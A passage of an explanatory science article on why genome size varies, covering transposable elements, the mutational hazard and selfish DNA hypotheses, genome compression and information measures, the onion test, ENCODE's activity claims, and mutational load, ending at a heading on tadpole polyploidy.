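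Weak silencing of transposable elements may help explain the growth of lungfish genomes. In the Australian lungfish, piRNAs have the normal length but are scarce. In the other two lungfishes, most seem to have broken down. In models, piRNA clusters need to make up more than 0.2 percent of a genome to hold back an invading element. The Australian lungfish barely reaches that figure and the other two fall well below it, while every other species in the comparison is above 4 percent. The South American lungfish also has only 23 genes for KRAB zinc fingers, compared with more than 300 in the other two lungfishes and in humans.

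That fits the South American species' faster growth but can't fully explain it. Chickens have about as few of these genes, and their genome is less than half as long as ours. The African lungfish also has damaged piRNAs, and its genome is less than half as long as its South American relative's. It's also hard to tell whether weak silencing came before or after the expansion, because the clusters' share of the genome would fall anyway if they stayed the same size while the rest grew.

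### Salamanders, frogs and a shrunken plant

Salamander genomes expanded separately from lungfish genomes, and LTR elements played a larger part. Repeats make up more than 75 percent of the hellbender's DNA, and one superfamily of LTR elements, Ty3, accounts for 14 percent. In Sun and Mueller's analysis, the family tree of the Ty3 sequences suggested that they descend from elements already present in early salamanders rather than from elements that jumped in from unrelated organisms.

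Kimura and colleagues found that 73 percent of the Iberian ribbed newt's genome is repetitive. DNA transposons are among its most abundant elements, so cut-and-paste elements can also build up in large numbers. Another 4.3 percent of the genome consists of a short repeated sequence. Other newts have a similar sequence, but the axolotl does not. About 1.5 Mb of DNA separates two neighbouring genes that help pattern the limbs. The transposable elements in this gap occur in much the same proportions as in the rest of the genome, which suggests that elements of every kind inserted there, rather than one kind that targets that site.

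Transposable elements can also be active in salamanders whose silencing genes are active. Carducci and colleagues measured RNA in the ovaries and testes of a fire-bellied newt and compared it with that of the African lungfish. The newt's elements were more active, and so were many of its silencing genes. The researchers suggest that most lungfish elements are old and broken, while the newt has younger copies and may have strengthened its silencing in response.

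Frogs have a wider range of ordinary-sized genomes, which makes them useful for studying where size differences come from. Rubio and colleagues compared 61 species with genomes from about 1 to 10 Gb. After allowing for shared ancestry, they found that longer genomes had more copies of four groups of transposable elements, three of them retrotransposons. Transposable elements make up about 35 percent of the western clawed frog's 1.45 Gb genome and about 77 percent of the mimic poison frog's genome of nearly 6 Gb. By these figures, they account for roughly 4.1 Gb of the 4.5 Gb difference between the two species. The ornate burrowing frog has a genome of only 1.07 Gb, and Carducci and colleagues note that it has short introns, few transposable elements and more active PIWI genes.

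Genomes can also shrink a long way. The humped bladderwort, a carnivorous water plant, has a genome of only about 0.1 Gb, yet it has close to 30,000 genes, as many as plants with genomes many times longer. Its ancestors went through more than one whole-genome duplication, so its lineage must have lost a great deal of DNA since then, most of it from outside genes.

### Repeats and genome size across animals

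These cases fit a wider pattern. *Effective population size does not explain long-term variation in genome size* found a link between transposable elements and genome size across 672 animal species, which held after correction for shared ancestry. With the same correction, the elements accounted for 90 percent of the variation in genome size among molluscs, 63 percent among insects, 61 percent among ray-finned fishes and 53 percent among mammals, but only 4 percent among birds.

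Repeats missing from genome assemblies could have distorted such a comparison, so the researchers identified repeats directly from a sample of the raw sequence fragments. On 29 fly species, the results agreed well with those of a method that uses finished assemblies. But the approach undercounts short sequences repeated end to end. In one blood-sucking bug, it found 7 Mb of them, compared with about 400 Mb in an earlier study.

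That may be part of why birds are an exception. Bird genomes also vary little in length, so there is little variation to explain. Another possibility is that birds lose DNA about as fast as transposable elements add it, so their genomes turn over without growing.

Some correlation between repeats and genome size is inevitable, because repeats are part of the genome. A genome that gains 10 Gb of LINEs becomes 10 Gb longer. The result therefore shows which kind of DNA varies most, but doesn't explain why a salamander has so much more of it than a frog.

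### The mutational hazard hypothesis

In 2003 Michael Lynch and John Conery proposed that differences in population size explain why genome size varies among lineages. Their idea, which Lynch later developed into the mutational hazard hypothesis, assumes that most extra DNA is slightly harmful. Even if the DNA does nothing itself, it adds places where a mutation can do damage. For example, a mutation in an inserted element might disrupt how the cell cuts out an intron, or switch on a gene at the wrong time.

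The selective disadvantage of an insertion is roughly the number of sites where a mutation would do harm, multiplied by the mutation rate per site. If an insertion has 100 such sites and each mutates once in 100 million generations, carriers leave on average one-millionth fewer offspring than non-carriers.

Whether selection can act on such a small disadvantage depends on genetic drift. Drift is the random change in how common a variant is because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others, and it is stronger in small populations. Biologists measure its strength by the effective population size, Nₑ, which is the size of an idealised population in which drift would be equally strong. Nₑ is usually far below the actual head count. For humans it is about 20,000, because it reflects a long history in which our ancestors were few.

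If a carrier of one copy pays a cost s, a standard formula gives the insertion's chance of reaching fixation, compared with that of an insertion that costs nothing:

4Nₑs / (e^(4Nₑs) − 1)

For a cost of one in a million, it gives the following results.

| Effective population size | Chance of fixation, compared with a harmless insertion |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 98 percent |
| 61,000 | 88 percent |
| 1 million | 7 percent |
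| 10 million | Less than one in a quadrillion |

Selection almost certainly removes the insertion in the largest of these populations but hardly affects it in the smallest, where its frequency drifts as if it were harmless. Over millions of years, many thousands of such insertions would give the species with the smallest population a much longer genome than the species with the largest.

Real species span this whole range. In *A Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes*, Lewin and Eyre-Walker (2026) estimated Nₑ for 120 species. For a species with two sets of chromosomes, the estimate is the genetic diversity at sites free of selection divided by four times the mutation rate. Their estimates run from 12,500 for the green monkey to 88 million for a single-celled *Paramecium*. The median was 61,000 for mammals and 8.5 million for fungi.

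The hypothesis is attractive because it uses ordinary population genetics to explain why microbes tend to have compact genomes and large animals tend to have long ones. It does not require the extra DNA to be beneficial or a special event to have occurred in each lineage.

### Testing it across many species

If the hypothesis is right, species with smaller effective populations should have longer genomes. Lewin and Eyre-Walker tested this using genome sizes for 63 animals and plants. In an ordinary regression, smaller effective populations did go with longer genomes, and population size accounted for 53 percent of the variation in genome size. After they corrected for shared ancestry, it accounted for only 2 percent, which was not statistically significant.

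*Effective population size does not explain long-term variation in genome size* tested the same prediction in 807 animal species, using a different measure of drift, dN/dS. This is the ratio of fixed mutations that change a protein to fixed mutations that don't, adjusted for how often each could occur. Most protein-changing mutations are slightly harmful, and few reach fixation where selection is effective, so dN/dS should rise as drift gets stronger. It accounted for about 28 percent of the variation in genome size in an ordinary regression, but about 0.1 percent after correction for ancestry. A second way of estimating dN/dS gave a very weak relationship in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

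The uncorrected results came largely from differences between major groups. Mammals have small effective populations and long genomes, while insects usually have large effective populations and short genomes. But mammals and insects differ in many other ways, and the relationship between effective population size and genome length mostly disappears within each group. Among mammals, species that seem to have experienced more drift had, if anything, less DNA in transposable elements.

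Both measures of drift are imperfect and could miss a real effect. Genetic diversity reflects drift only since the population's current variants arose, which is far less time than a genome takes to expand. The dN/dS ratio covers a longer period but is noisy. Large, long-lived animals should have smaller populations and therefore higher ratios, yet in the main analysis body mass accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in the ratio. The two measures have opposite weaknesses but agree, which counts in favour of the negative result.

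Correcting for ancestry also limits what the tests can detect. Lewin and Eyre-Walker found that most of the variation in effective population size lies between major groups. If the ancestors of mammals went through one fall in population size and one genome expansion, the correction treats this as a single event, however many living mammals are in the sample. The tests therefore show that the broad correlation is weak evidence for the hypothesis, but they don't rule out a role for drift in those ancient expansions.

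Salamanders allow a narrower test, since related species live in similar ways but differ greatly in genome size. In *Genomic Gigantism is not Associated with Reduced Selection Efficiency in Neotropical Salamanders*, Rios-Carlos, Segovia-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) compared seven species with genomes above 53 Gb and eight with genomes of about 30 Gb or less. (The smallest, at about 12 Gb, is below the older minimum of 14 Gb for salamanders.)

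Selection might be weaker in the large genomes for a reason besides population size. Chromosomes of any length usually recombine at only one or two points when an animal makes eggs or sperm. All these salamanders have 13 pairs of chromosomes, so a species with a longer genome should have fewer exchanges per million base pairs. Harmful and useful variants then stay linked for longer, which makes it harder for selection to act on them separately.

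The researchers found no relationship between genome size and dN/dS. For 166 of the 207 genes they examined, a single dN/dS ratio fitted both groups of species best. Among the other 41 genes, the ratio was higher in the large genomes for 21 and in the small ones for 20. A second analysis, with more genes but only six species, gave mixed results. The ratio was higher in the large genomes for 104 genes and in the small ones for only 14, as the hypothesis predicts. But a more specific test for weakened selection gave the opposite result, with 40 genes under stronger selection in the large genomes and 18 under weaker selection. Species with large genomes did not have smaller geographic ranges either, though range is only a crude guide to population size.

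### Where drift may matter

The evidence supports the hypothesis better in some groups, such as lungfishes. Fuselli, Greco and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxation of Natural Selection in the Evolution of the Giant Lungfish Genomes*, compared 1,790 genes in five lungfishes and ten other vertebrates. Selection appeared weaker in the lungfishes for 139 genes and stronger for only six. Lungfish cells also transcribed a great deal of DNA that belongs to neither genes nor transposable elements, a waste that efficient selection ought to limit. In the Australian lungfish, 24 to 39 percent of the RNA came from such DNA, depending on the tissue, compared with an average of 3 percent in other bony fishes.

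Fuselli and colleagues suggest that lungfish populations shrank when the group declined more than 300 million years ago, and that this weakened selection and let transposable elements spread. The timing fits the fossil evidence on cell size, but a fall in the number of species does not prove that the surviving species had small populations. The axolotl and the newt in their sample showed no similar weakening of selection. The salamander and lungfish results can both be right if drift contributed to genome expansion in lungfish but not in salamanders.

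Studies of closely related species have also found larger genomes where populations are smaller. *Effective population size does not explain long-term variation in genome size* lists examples from fruit flies, killifishes and a family of freshwater crustaceans. The same pattern appears among populations of a single fruit fly species. The paper proposes that genetic drift affects how fast transposable elements build up in the short term, but that the effect fades over longer periods as each lineage's elements, defences and deletion rate matter more.

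The hypothesis depends on how hazardous each insertion is, as well as on population size. Salamanders appear to have low mutation rates, so each insertion may harm them less than it would other animals. None of the broad tests measured this harm in each species. A version of the hypothesis that included it could be consistent with the test results, but would no longer explain genome size by population size alone.

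### Selfish DNA

In 1980 two pairs of researchers, W. Ford Doolittle with Carmen Sapienza and Leslie Orgel with Francis Crick, argued that biologists could explain repeated DNA without finding any benefit to the organism, because self-copying alone tends to make a sequence more common. They called such sequences selfish DNA, a metaphor that implies no intention.

Suppose each copy of an element produces u new copies per generation on average and lowers its carrier's number of offspring by a fraction s. Ignoring deletion, the number of copies grows whenever u is greater than s. An element will therefore spread if each copy produces one new copy per 100,000 generations on average and lowers the carrier's number of offspring by one in a million, even though it only harms its carrier.

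Nₑ does not appear in this condition, so the average copy number of an active element that does little harm can rise in large populations as well as small ones. Growth stops when silencing or mutation lowers u, or when harm increases because more copies lead to more accidental recombination between them. Once a copy is dead, it can no longer offset its harm by copying itself, and drift or selection determines whether it spreads or is lost. The two hypotheses therefore apply to different stages of an element's history.

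The selfish DNA hypothesis explains well why self-copying elements fill giant genomes, and why LINEs could dominate in lungfishes and LTR elements in the axolotl. It explains the differences between lineages less well. Pufferfishes also have transposable elements, yet their genomes are among the shortest of any vertebrate. Explaining that also requires differences in silencing, deletion or how harmful extra DNA is.

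### Selection on cell size

In other hypotheses, the amount of DNA matters regardless of its sequence. Animals with more DNA tend to have larger cells that divide more slowly. The biologist Thomas Cavalier-Smith proposed that a large cell needs a large nucleus, and that extra DNA helps to fill it. Selection for larger cells would then favour longer genomes. In the related nucleotypic hypothesis, selection acts on the effects of DNA amount, such as how fast cells divide or how fast the body uses energy.

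Transposable elements can still supply the DNA under these hypotheses, but the reason a lineage keeps or loses it differs. Birds are the usual example, since flight takes a lot of energy and small cells may suit a high metabolic rate. Bird species with longer genomes tend to have lower metabolic rates and heavier bodies. But heavier birds also tend to have smaller populations, so the mutational hazard hypothesis predicts a similar relationship between genome length and body mass.

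Evidence from frogs suggests that the speed of development may limit genome size. Couch's spadefoot, a desert species whose tadpoles must mature before their rain pools dry up, has a genome of only about 0.48 Gb. Rubio and colleagues found that the abundance of several groups of elements was related to the length of the tadpole stage in 39 species. They propose that frogs under pressure to develop quickly may remove elements more effectively. By contrast, many salamanders with large genomes live in permanent water or breed on land, where slow development may be less harmful.

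These explanations can all be partly right. Transposable elements supply the DNA, silencing and deletion affect how fast it builds up, and the effects of extra DNA on cells may set a limit that depends on how the animal lives. Genetic drift may raise that limit in some lineages.

A lineage could gain or lose several billion base pairs through any of these processes without its brain needing more or fewer instructions. The South American lungfish lineage has been adding DNA equal to the length of the human genome, or 750 megabytes of raw storage, about every eight million years, mostly by accumulating copies of transposable elements. Kimura and colleagues found that genes involved in signalling between neurons were over-represented among the genes with the longest introns in the newt, the axolotl and the African lungfish. The same categories were not over-represented in humans. But inserted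 elements made those introns long, and the cell cuts introns out before it makes the protein, so the finding doesn't show that larger genomes carry more instructions for the brain.

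## How much of a genome carries instructions

Only a small part of the human genome seems to carry instructions, and the share is probably even smaller in much longer genomes. Comparisons between mammals put the human share at roughly 5 to 11 percent, although some biologists think it is far higher. Compressed size, like total length, is a poor measure of how much of a genome carries instructions, because compression removes some of the surplus but does not distinguish a working gene from random letters.

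### Length, description and function

A genome has a length, a shortest description and an amount of functional sequence, and the three can differ enormously. The length is two bits for every base pair. The shortest description is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the sequence and then stops, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. *The complexity landscape of viral genomes* writes it as

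K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

where x is the sequence, p is a program, l(p) is the program's length in bits and U is a general-purpose computer. Functional sequence is the part whose order of bases natural selection preserves because changing it does harm.

If a genome consisted of a single gene of 1,000 letters, with no pattern in them and every letter essential, its length, its shortest description and the instructions it carries would each be 2,000 bits. If a transposable element 500 letters long then left 100 copies of itself after the gene, the genome would become 51 times as long, but a program could print it from the gene, one copy of the element and the number 100, which together take about 3,000 bits. If the extra 50,000 letters were random instead, no program could do much better than list them, so the shortest description would grow as much as the length. Neither addition would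 give the organism any new instructions.

Old copies of an element fall between these extremes, because mutations make them differ from one another. A program then has to record which letters changed and what they changed to. If a fraction p of the letters have changed at random, the cost per letter is about

h(p) + p log₂ 3, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

When a tenth of the letters have changed, this comes to 0.63 bits per letter, or about 31,000 bits for all 100 copies.

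| Imaginary genome | Length (bits) | Shortest description (bits) | Functional sequence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gene alone | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| The gene and 100 identical copies of an element | 102,000 | about 3,000 | 2,000 |
| The gene and 100 copies with a tenth of their letters changed | 102,000 | about 34,000 | 2,000 |
| The gene and 50,000 random letters | 102,000 | about 102,000 | 2,000 |

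Dead elements therefore take more bits to describe as they decay. A genome's Kolmogorov complexity could increase tenfold without any change in its genes.

### Compressing real genomes

No method can find the shortest description of every sequence, but a compressed file gives an upper limit on its length. DNA compressors predict each letter from the ones before it. If the compressor gave the correct letter a probability q, storing that letter takes −log₂ q bits. That is 2 bits if all four letters were given equal probability, and 0.15 bits if the correct one was given a probability of 0.9.

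Silva, Pratas and Pinho (2020), in *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks*, used a small neural network to combine the predictions of many such models. Their program compressed the human genome to 561 megabytes, about a quarter less than the 750 megabytes needed at two bits per letter. It compressed the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, which has few repeats, from about 1.16 megabytes to 1.09, a reduction of only 6 percent. A newer program, described in *Hecate* (Szewczyk and Rahmann, 2026), uses about 1.56 bits per letter for a complete human genome and 1.60 for a rat's.

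The human genome is at least half transposable elements, yet compression saves only a quarter, probably because most of the copies are old. Palazzo and Gregory note that mutation has degraded them so badly that estimates of their total share range from one-half to two-thirds of the genome. They resemble the third row of the table much more than the second. Better compressors may find patterns that current ones miss, so the shortest description could be well below 561 megabytes.

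Longer genomes can compress further. Silva and colleagues reduced the Norway spruce genome to 1.71 gigabytes. *Sequence Compression Benchmark (SCB) database* (Kryukov, Ueda and colleagues, 2020) lists an uncompressed spruce file of 13.4 gigabytes at about one byte per letter, which would be 3.35 gigabytes at two bits per letter. If both teams used similar assemblies, compression halved the spruce genome from its two-bit size. This narrows the gap with the human genome, but the compressed spruce genome is still three times as large as the compressed human one, so compressed size does not rank the two species by cognitive capacity.

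The size of a genome's description also depends on what data the recipient already has. Silva and colleagues compressed a chimpanzee genome to about 3.5 percent of its original file size, or roughly 100 megabytes, by letting the program refer to a human genome. They note that a person's genome can fit in about 4 megabytes when another human genome is the reference. Each of these figures measures how much information a particular recipient still needs, so none of them is the single true information content of a genome.

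### Information about an environment

The physicist Christoph Adami proposed a measure called physical complexity, which comes closer to what people usually mean by genetic information. According to *Self-Organisation of Evolving Agent Populations in Digital Ecosystems* (2012), he needed a new measure because the information in DNA is not proportional to its length. In *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, Adami and Ofria define a genome's complexity as the amount of information it stores about its environment. This is roughly the number of functional base pairs.

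To estimate it, a researcher lines up the same stretch of DNA from many members of a population and looks at each position in turn. If the four letters occur there with frequencies p, the information at that position is

2 − H bits, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

A position where everyone has an A counts for 2 bits. If half the population has an A and half has a G, it counts for 1 bit, and if all four letters are equally common, it counts for 0 bits. Adding up the positions gives the total, at least when they act independently. In the imaginary genomes above, the essential gene would score 2,000 bits. The extra DNA would score close to zero once mutation had had enough time to scramble it, whether it began as repeats or random letters.

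The environment matters because it determines which mutations are harmful. A gene for eyesight holds information about a lit environment. In a fish population that has moved into a dark cave, mutations can ruin the gene without harming the fish, and the gene's physical complexity falls even though its length does not. *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences* calls the information content of a genome without reference to an environment "a meaningless concept".

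Adami and Ofria tested the idea on digital organisms, computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for space. In a fixed environment, natural selection made these programs more complex as they accumulated information about it. Real populations are harder to measure. Szewczyk and Rahmann cite an estimate that a typical person differs from a reference human genome at about 0.6 percent of base pairs. Because all humans have recent common ancestors, nearly every position would look fixed, and junk would score almost as highly as genes. The formula works only if there has been enough time for alternative bases to be tested at each position. Biologists therefore compare different mammals, whose lineages have been accumulating mutations separately for tens of millions of years.

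*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) raises a different objection. The way mutation works in a particular environment may make some positions predictable even if their letters don't affect fitness, and physical complexity would count these positions as information. Physical complexity is still a much better guide to instructions than length or compressed size, because it leaves out most DNA that selection does not preserve.

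### The onion test

Biologists have argued about how much DNA is functional since they first found large amounts of repetitive sequence. In 1968 two of the discoverers, Roy Britten and David Kohne, called it "repugnant" to suppose that about half the DNA of higher organisms is trivial. The term "junk DNA" became popular after the geneticist Susumu Ohno used it in 1972 for spare copies of genes that mutation had disabled. Most biologists who use the term now also apply it to other DNA that does nothing for the organism.

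Not all non-coding DNA is junk. Some non-coding sequences are switches that turn genes on and off, and others code for RNA that works without ever becoming protein. But the sequences known to have such functions take up little of the genome. Palazzo and Gregory cite data suggesting that in human introns, which have a median length of about 1,500 letters, most of the sequence that selection preserves lies within 150 letters of either end.

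In 2007 Gregory proposed the onion test for anyone who thinks they have found a function that explains non-coding DNA in general. As an argument it goes like this:

1. Suppose that most non-coding DNA in every species does the same job, such as regulating genes or protecting them from mutation.
2. A species with much more non-coding DNA must then need much more of that job done, or do it much less efficiently.
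3. An onion has about five times as much DNA as a human. Within the onion's genus, *Allium*, genomes range from 7 to 31.5 picograms (about 7 to 31 Gb) without extra sets of chromosomes.
4. Nothing suggests that an onion needs five times as much regulation or protection as a human, or that one *Allium* species needs four and a half times as much as another.
5. The proposed job therefore can't account for most non-coding DNA in every species.

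The comparison within *Allium* is the more persuasive part because traits shared by all plants can't explain differences between its species. This excludes the speculation that plants need more regulation than animals because they can't move away from trouble. Ewan Birney, who led the analysis for the human genome project ENCODE, suggested extra chromosome sets as one reason for onions' large genomes, but an onion has the usual two sets.

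This conclusion rules out a universal function for most non-coding DNA, though it doesn't show that most human DNA is junk. All human DNA could be functional even if the onion carries a large surplus. The molecular biologists John Mattick and Marcel Dinger made a similar argument in 2013, accepting that some species carry unnecessary DNA but saying that nobody knew how much of it humans have. They also pointed out that non-coding DNA tends to increase with developmental complexity, and that only a complex organism with very little non-coding DNA would disprove the link, but they knew of no such organism.

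Pufferfishes seem to be a problem for this view, since they have a full set of vertebrate organs, including a brain, with about an eighth as much DNA as humans. Greater human complexity might account for that difference, but it would leave unexplained why a mouse needs almost as much DNA as a person.

### Bulk DNA and lineage-specific uses

One possible answer to the onion test is that DNA is useful for its bulk. Cavalier-Smith, for example, proposed that it fills the nuclei of large cells. This could explain why an *Allium* species with a long genome keeps its extra DNA, if its larger cells suit the way it lives.

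If DNA works only as filler, it adds almost nothing to the count of instructions, because any sequence of the same length would do as well. If all 16 billion base pairs of an onion's genome were filler, the only useful information in them would be their number, which takes just 34 bits to write down. For this purpose, the filler would still be junk even if the plant died without it.

Another reply to the onion test is that extra DNA may have different functions in different species. Onions might use theirs to respond to the soil, and humans might use theirs to build brains. The test doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to universal functions. But this reply needs a separate explanation for each group with a long genome, and often for close relatives within one group. These explanations also have to account for the transposable elements in the DNA. Some of these elements have become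 useful switches, but Palazzo and Gregory found evidence of a function for only a tiny minority. And if each lineage used its DNA differently, the same number of base pairs would mean different things in different species, so genome length still couldn't be used to rank them by the instructions they carry.

### ENCODE and biochemical activity

The best-known evidence for widespread function came from ENCODE (the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements), a project in which hundreds of scientists mapped chemical activity across the human genome. In 2012 the project assigned a "biochemical function" to 80 percent of the genome. A stretch of DNA qualified if, for example, some type of cell transcribed it into RNA, a protein attached to it, or the proteins that package it carried certain chemical marks. News reports said the result had disproved the idea of junk DNA.

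Critics replied that DNA can be active without being useful. Proteins that control genes recognise sites only about 10 letters long, and sites that short turn up by chance all over a long genome. ENCODE found that regions occupied by such proteins cover about 8.5 percent of the genome. Palazzo and Gregory point out that less than half of the letters in those regions belong to a recognisable binding site, and that selection preserves only about 60 percent of these. At most 2.6 percent of the genome is therefore both part of a binding site and preserved by selection.

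The transcribed share of the genome also shrinks if short-lived or rare RNA is excluded. In mouse cells, freshly made RNA comes from the DNA between genes almost as often as from the parts of genes that end up in finished messages. But very little of the RNA from between genes survives long enough to get the chemical tail that cells add to most finished messages. Many annotated human RNAs that don't code for protein are present at less than one copy per cell. Cells seem to make a lot of RNA by accident and destroy most of it. This reduces fitness so little that selection in a species with a small effective population could easily fail to prevent it.

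These arguments make accidental activity plausible, but they don't show how much to expect. Measuring that required a control, DNA that had never evolved to do anything in the cell that received it. In 2013 the computational biologist Sean Eddy proposed putting millions of letters of random sequence into human cells and repeating ENCODE's measurements. If the random DNA were as active as the natural genome, the activity ENCODE measured would not be evidence of function.

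### Random, reversed and foreign DNA

Yeast cells transcribe almost any DNA. Gvozdenov (2023) reports that a random DNA sequence of 18,000 letters produced about as much RNA as yeast genes do. Luthra, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory activity is the default DNA state in eukaryotes*, found that yeast transcribed more than 99 percent of the letters in DNA that had not evolved in yeast.

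Mammalian cells can behave very differently from yeast. In *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states* (2024), Camellato, Brosh and colleagues reversed the sequence of a human gene and its surroundings, about 101,000 letters in all, and put the result into yeast and mouse embryonic stem cells. Reversal destroys the gene's instructions but keeps its letter frequencies and the positions of its repeats. In yeast, both the natural and the reversed DNA had about three times as many starting points for transcription per 100,000 letters as the yeast genome. They placed a gene that yeast needed for survival next to eight of these accidental starting points, and it worked at all eight.

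In the mouse cells, the reversed DNA produced between zero and four fragments of RNA, compared with 10 to 30 for a typical stretch of mouse DNA of the same length without genes. The reversal itself may have been the cause, because it nearly quadrupled the number of places where a C comes just before a G. Mammalian DNA has unusually few of these CG pairs, which attract proteins that shut DNA down. The team therefore built another version without any CG pairs. It lost the chemical marks of repression but still produced almost no RNA. *Mammalian cells repress random DNA that yeast transcribes* (Eddy, 2024) drew attention to the contrast with yeast, though "repress" may be slightly too strong for DNA that stays silent even without those marks.

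This result is some evidence against the view that all the transcription ENCODE detected is noise. But the reversed piece was short for a mammal. Accidental starting points for transcription may be tens of thousands of letters apart in mammalian DNA, so the piece could have contained few of them. Embryonic stem cells may also silence more DNA than other cells do.

A much larger test uses human cells that carry about 40 percent of the genome of thale cress, a small weed, within one of their chromosomes. Brett Adey and Austen Ganley at the University of Auckland measured how often the cells began transcribing the plant DNA. Non-coding plant DNA had about 80 percent as many transcription starting points per 1,000 letters as non-coding human DNA, according to *New Scientist*, quoted in Sandwalk's *The activity of "random" DNA supports the junk DNA model* (2025). The post concludes that almost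 all the activity ENCODE detected is noise.

The Auckland group has since taken a more moderate position. In *The levels of background transcription and splicing in the human genome*, Ganley, Adey and colleagues (2026) report that transcription was sparser in the plant DNA than in the human genome, especially for RNA with the tail of a finished message. They think the human transcripts are a mix of noise and function, and that selection produced many of them. The plant DNA is also an imperfect stand-in for random sequence. Although transcription mostly began at places unrelated to the plant's genes, the introns that the human cells cut out of the RNA were mostly the plant's own, which suggests that the cells could read some of the plant's signals.

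Another study from the same group points further toward function. In *Pervasive transcription in the human genome exceeds background noise*, Adey, Maddock and colleagues (2026) ran a deep-learning model that predicts where human cells will start transcribing on the human genome and on reversed and shuffled versions of it. The model predicted at least four times as many starting points in the real genome as in the altered versions. Dinger, who had defended widespread function with Mattick, co-authored both studies.

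The two controls give very different estimates of noise. If plant DNA shows what happens by accident, about 80 percent of the starting points in human non-coding DNA could be accidental. If the model is right about scrambled human DNA, the share is at most 25 percent. The choice of control probably explains part of the gap. *Explore features of DNA sequences in orchestrating cis-regulation*, a summary by one of Luthra's co-authors, reports that purely random DNA should have minimal activity in human cells, but that randomised DNA with the same frequencies of neighbouring letter pairs as human DNA should have much of human DNA's activity. A model's prediction is also weaker evidence than a measurement in cells, particularly for sequences unlike those it was trained on.

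Even if the higher estimate of non-random activity is correct, ENCODE's 80 percent would not measure how much of the genome carries instructions. Adey and colleagues list several explanations for the excess besides functional RNA. Mutation may tend to create starting points for transcription by chance, or cells may need to transcribe a lot of DNA for some general reason. A starting point also takes up far fewer letters than the RNA transcribed from it. If a cell benefits from transcribing a stretch of 50,000 letters, perhaps because this keeps the DNA accessible, the few hundred letters that start transcription may be the only ones whose order matters.

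### How many mutations selection can remove

Mutation sets a limit on functional sequence that doesn't depend on how anyone defines activity. Human DNA changes at a rate of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per base per generation. Each child has two sets of chromosomes, so the number of new mutations is

2 × G × μ

where G is the length of one set and μ is the mutation rate. For a human this gives about 75. For the marbled lungfish, at 130 Gb, it gives about 3,100, if the lungfish has the same mutation rate as humans. That is an assumption, not a measurement.

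Multiplying by the share of letters where a change does harm gives the number of harmful mutations in each new individual.

| Share of letters where a change does harm | Harmful mutations per human | Harmful mutations per marbled lungfish |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 75 | 3,100 |
| 80 percent | 60 | 2,500 |
| 10 percent | 7.5 | 310 |
| 1 percent | 0.75 | 31 |

A population stays healthy only if selection removes harmful mutations as fast as new ones arrive. In the simplest model, each mutation reduces fitness independently of the others. If every individual receives U new harmful mutations, average fitness eventually falls to e^(−U) times what it would be without them. To keep the population steady, each couple would then need about 2e^U children for an average of two to survive and reproduce. That is about five children if U is 1 and more than 10²⁶ if U is 60.

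The simplest model is too strict, because individuals compete with one another. If those with the largest number of harmful mutations fail to reproduce, each failure removes many mutations at once. Palazzo and Gregory cite estimates that humans sustain between 2.1 and 10 harmful mutations per generation. Assuming somewhat more than 75 new mutations in total, they conclude that at most about 10 percent of the human genome has a detectable function. Comparisons between mammals, which rest on different evidence, give a similar figure.

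The limit applies to the amount of functional sequence, whatever the length of the genome. If a species can tolerate at most U harmful mutations per generation, the number of letters that selection can maintain is about

U / 2μ

If each offspring can tolerate at most ten new harmful mutations, the human mutation rate limits the instructions in a genome to about 420 Mb. That is about 13 percent of the human genome but only 0.3 percent of the marbled lungfish's. Adding another 100 Gb to the lungfish genome wouldn't raise the limit.

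A lower mutation rate would raise the limit on how much of a genome selection can maintain. Salamanders appear to have low rates, and lungfishes may too. If the marbled lungfish's rate were a tenth of the human one, selection could maintain about 4.2 Gb of its genome, which is more than the whole human genome but only 3 percent of the lungfish's. For the lungfish to have only 75 new mutations per generation, its rate would have to be about 40 times lower than ours. The limit also depends on how well a species tolerates harmful mutations, and fish that lay many eggs can withstand losing more offspring than humans can.

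The argument doesn't strictly refute the claim that 80 percent of human DNA does something. If only one letter in ten within that 80 percent mattered, each child would have about six harmful mutations, which is within the estimated range. Mutation limits the number of letters whose identity matters, which are the letters that carry instructions. The limit doesn't apply to DNA that works through its bulk, because swapping one letter for another doesn't change the amount of DNA.

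## How the bulk of DNA changes cells and brains

Extra DNA can leave an animal with fewer neurons even if the DNA carries no instructions, because cells with more DNA are larger and fewer of them fit into a brain. An experiment on frog tadpoles supports most of the steps in this explanation, and salamanders may show the effect over millions of years. The evidence that extra DNA makes animals worse at learning is much weaker and comes mostly from maze tests on newts in the 1950s. Genome length varies too little among mammals and among birds for the effect to explain much about their brains.

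### From more DNA to fewer neurons

Nucleotypic effects depend on the amount of DNA, not its sequence, and they start in the nucleus. A nucleus has to be larger to hold more DNA, and cells with larger nuclei are usually larger. This correlation holds in animals, plants and microbes, although biologists still disagree about its cause. Larger cells tend to divide more slowly, since a cell has to copy all its DNA and make enough material for two cells before it splits. A growing brain with more DNA per cell should therefore end up with fewer, larger neurons.

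A simple formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose the volume of an average neuron rises in proportion to the DNA in it, and neurons always fill the same share of the brain. If two animals have brain volumes B₁ and B₂ and amounts of DNA per cell D₁ and D₂, their neuron numbers are related by

N₂/N₁ = (B₂/B₁) / (D₂/D₁)

An animal with 1.5 times as much DNA per cell and a brain of the same size would have two-thirds as many neurons. With twice as much DNA, it would have half as many, unless its brain also doubled in size.

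The formula leaves out everything else that affects the size of a neuron. *The Control of Neuron Number* (Williams and Herrup, 1988) reports that roughly seven-eighths of the neurons in a human brain are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum. These cells have the same genome as the vastly larger motor neurons that reach from the spinal cord to the foot. The formula is therefore useful only for comparing animals whose brains are made of similar kinds of neuron.

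### Tadpoles with an extra set of chromosomes

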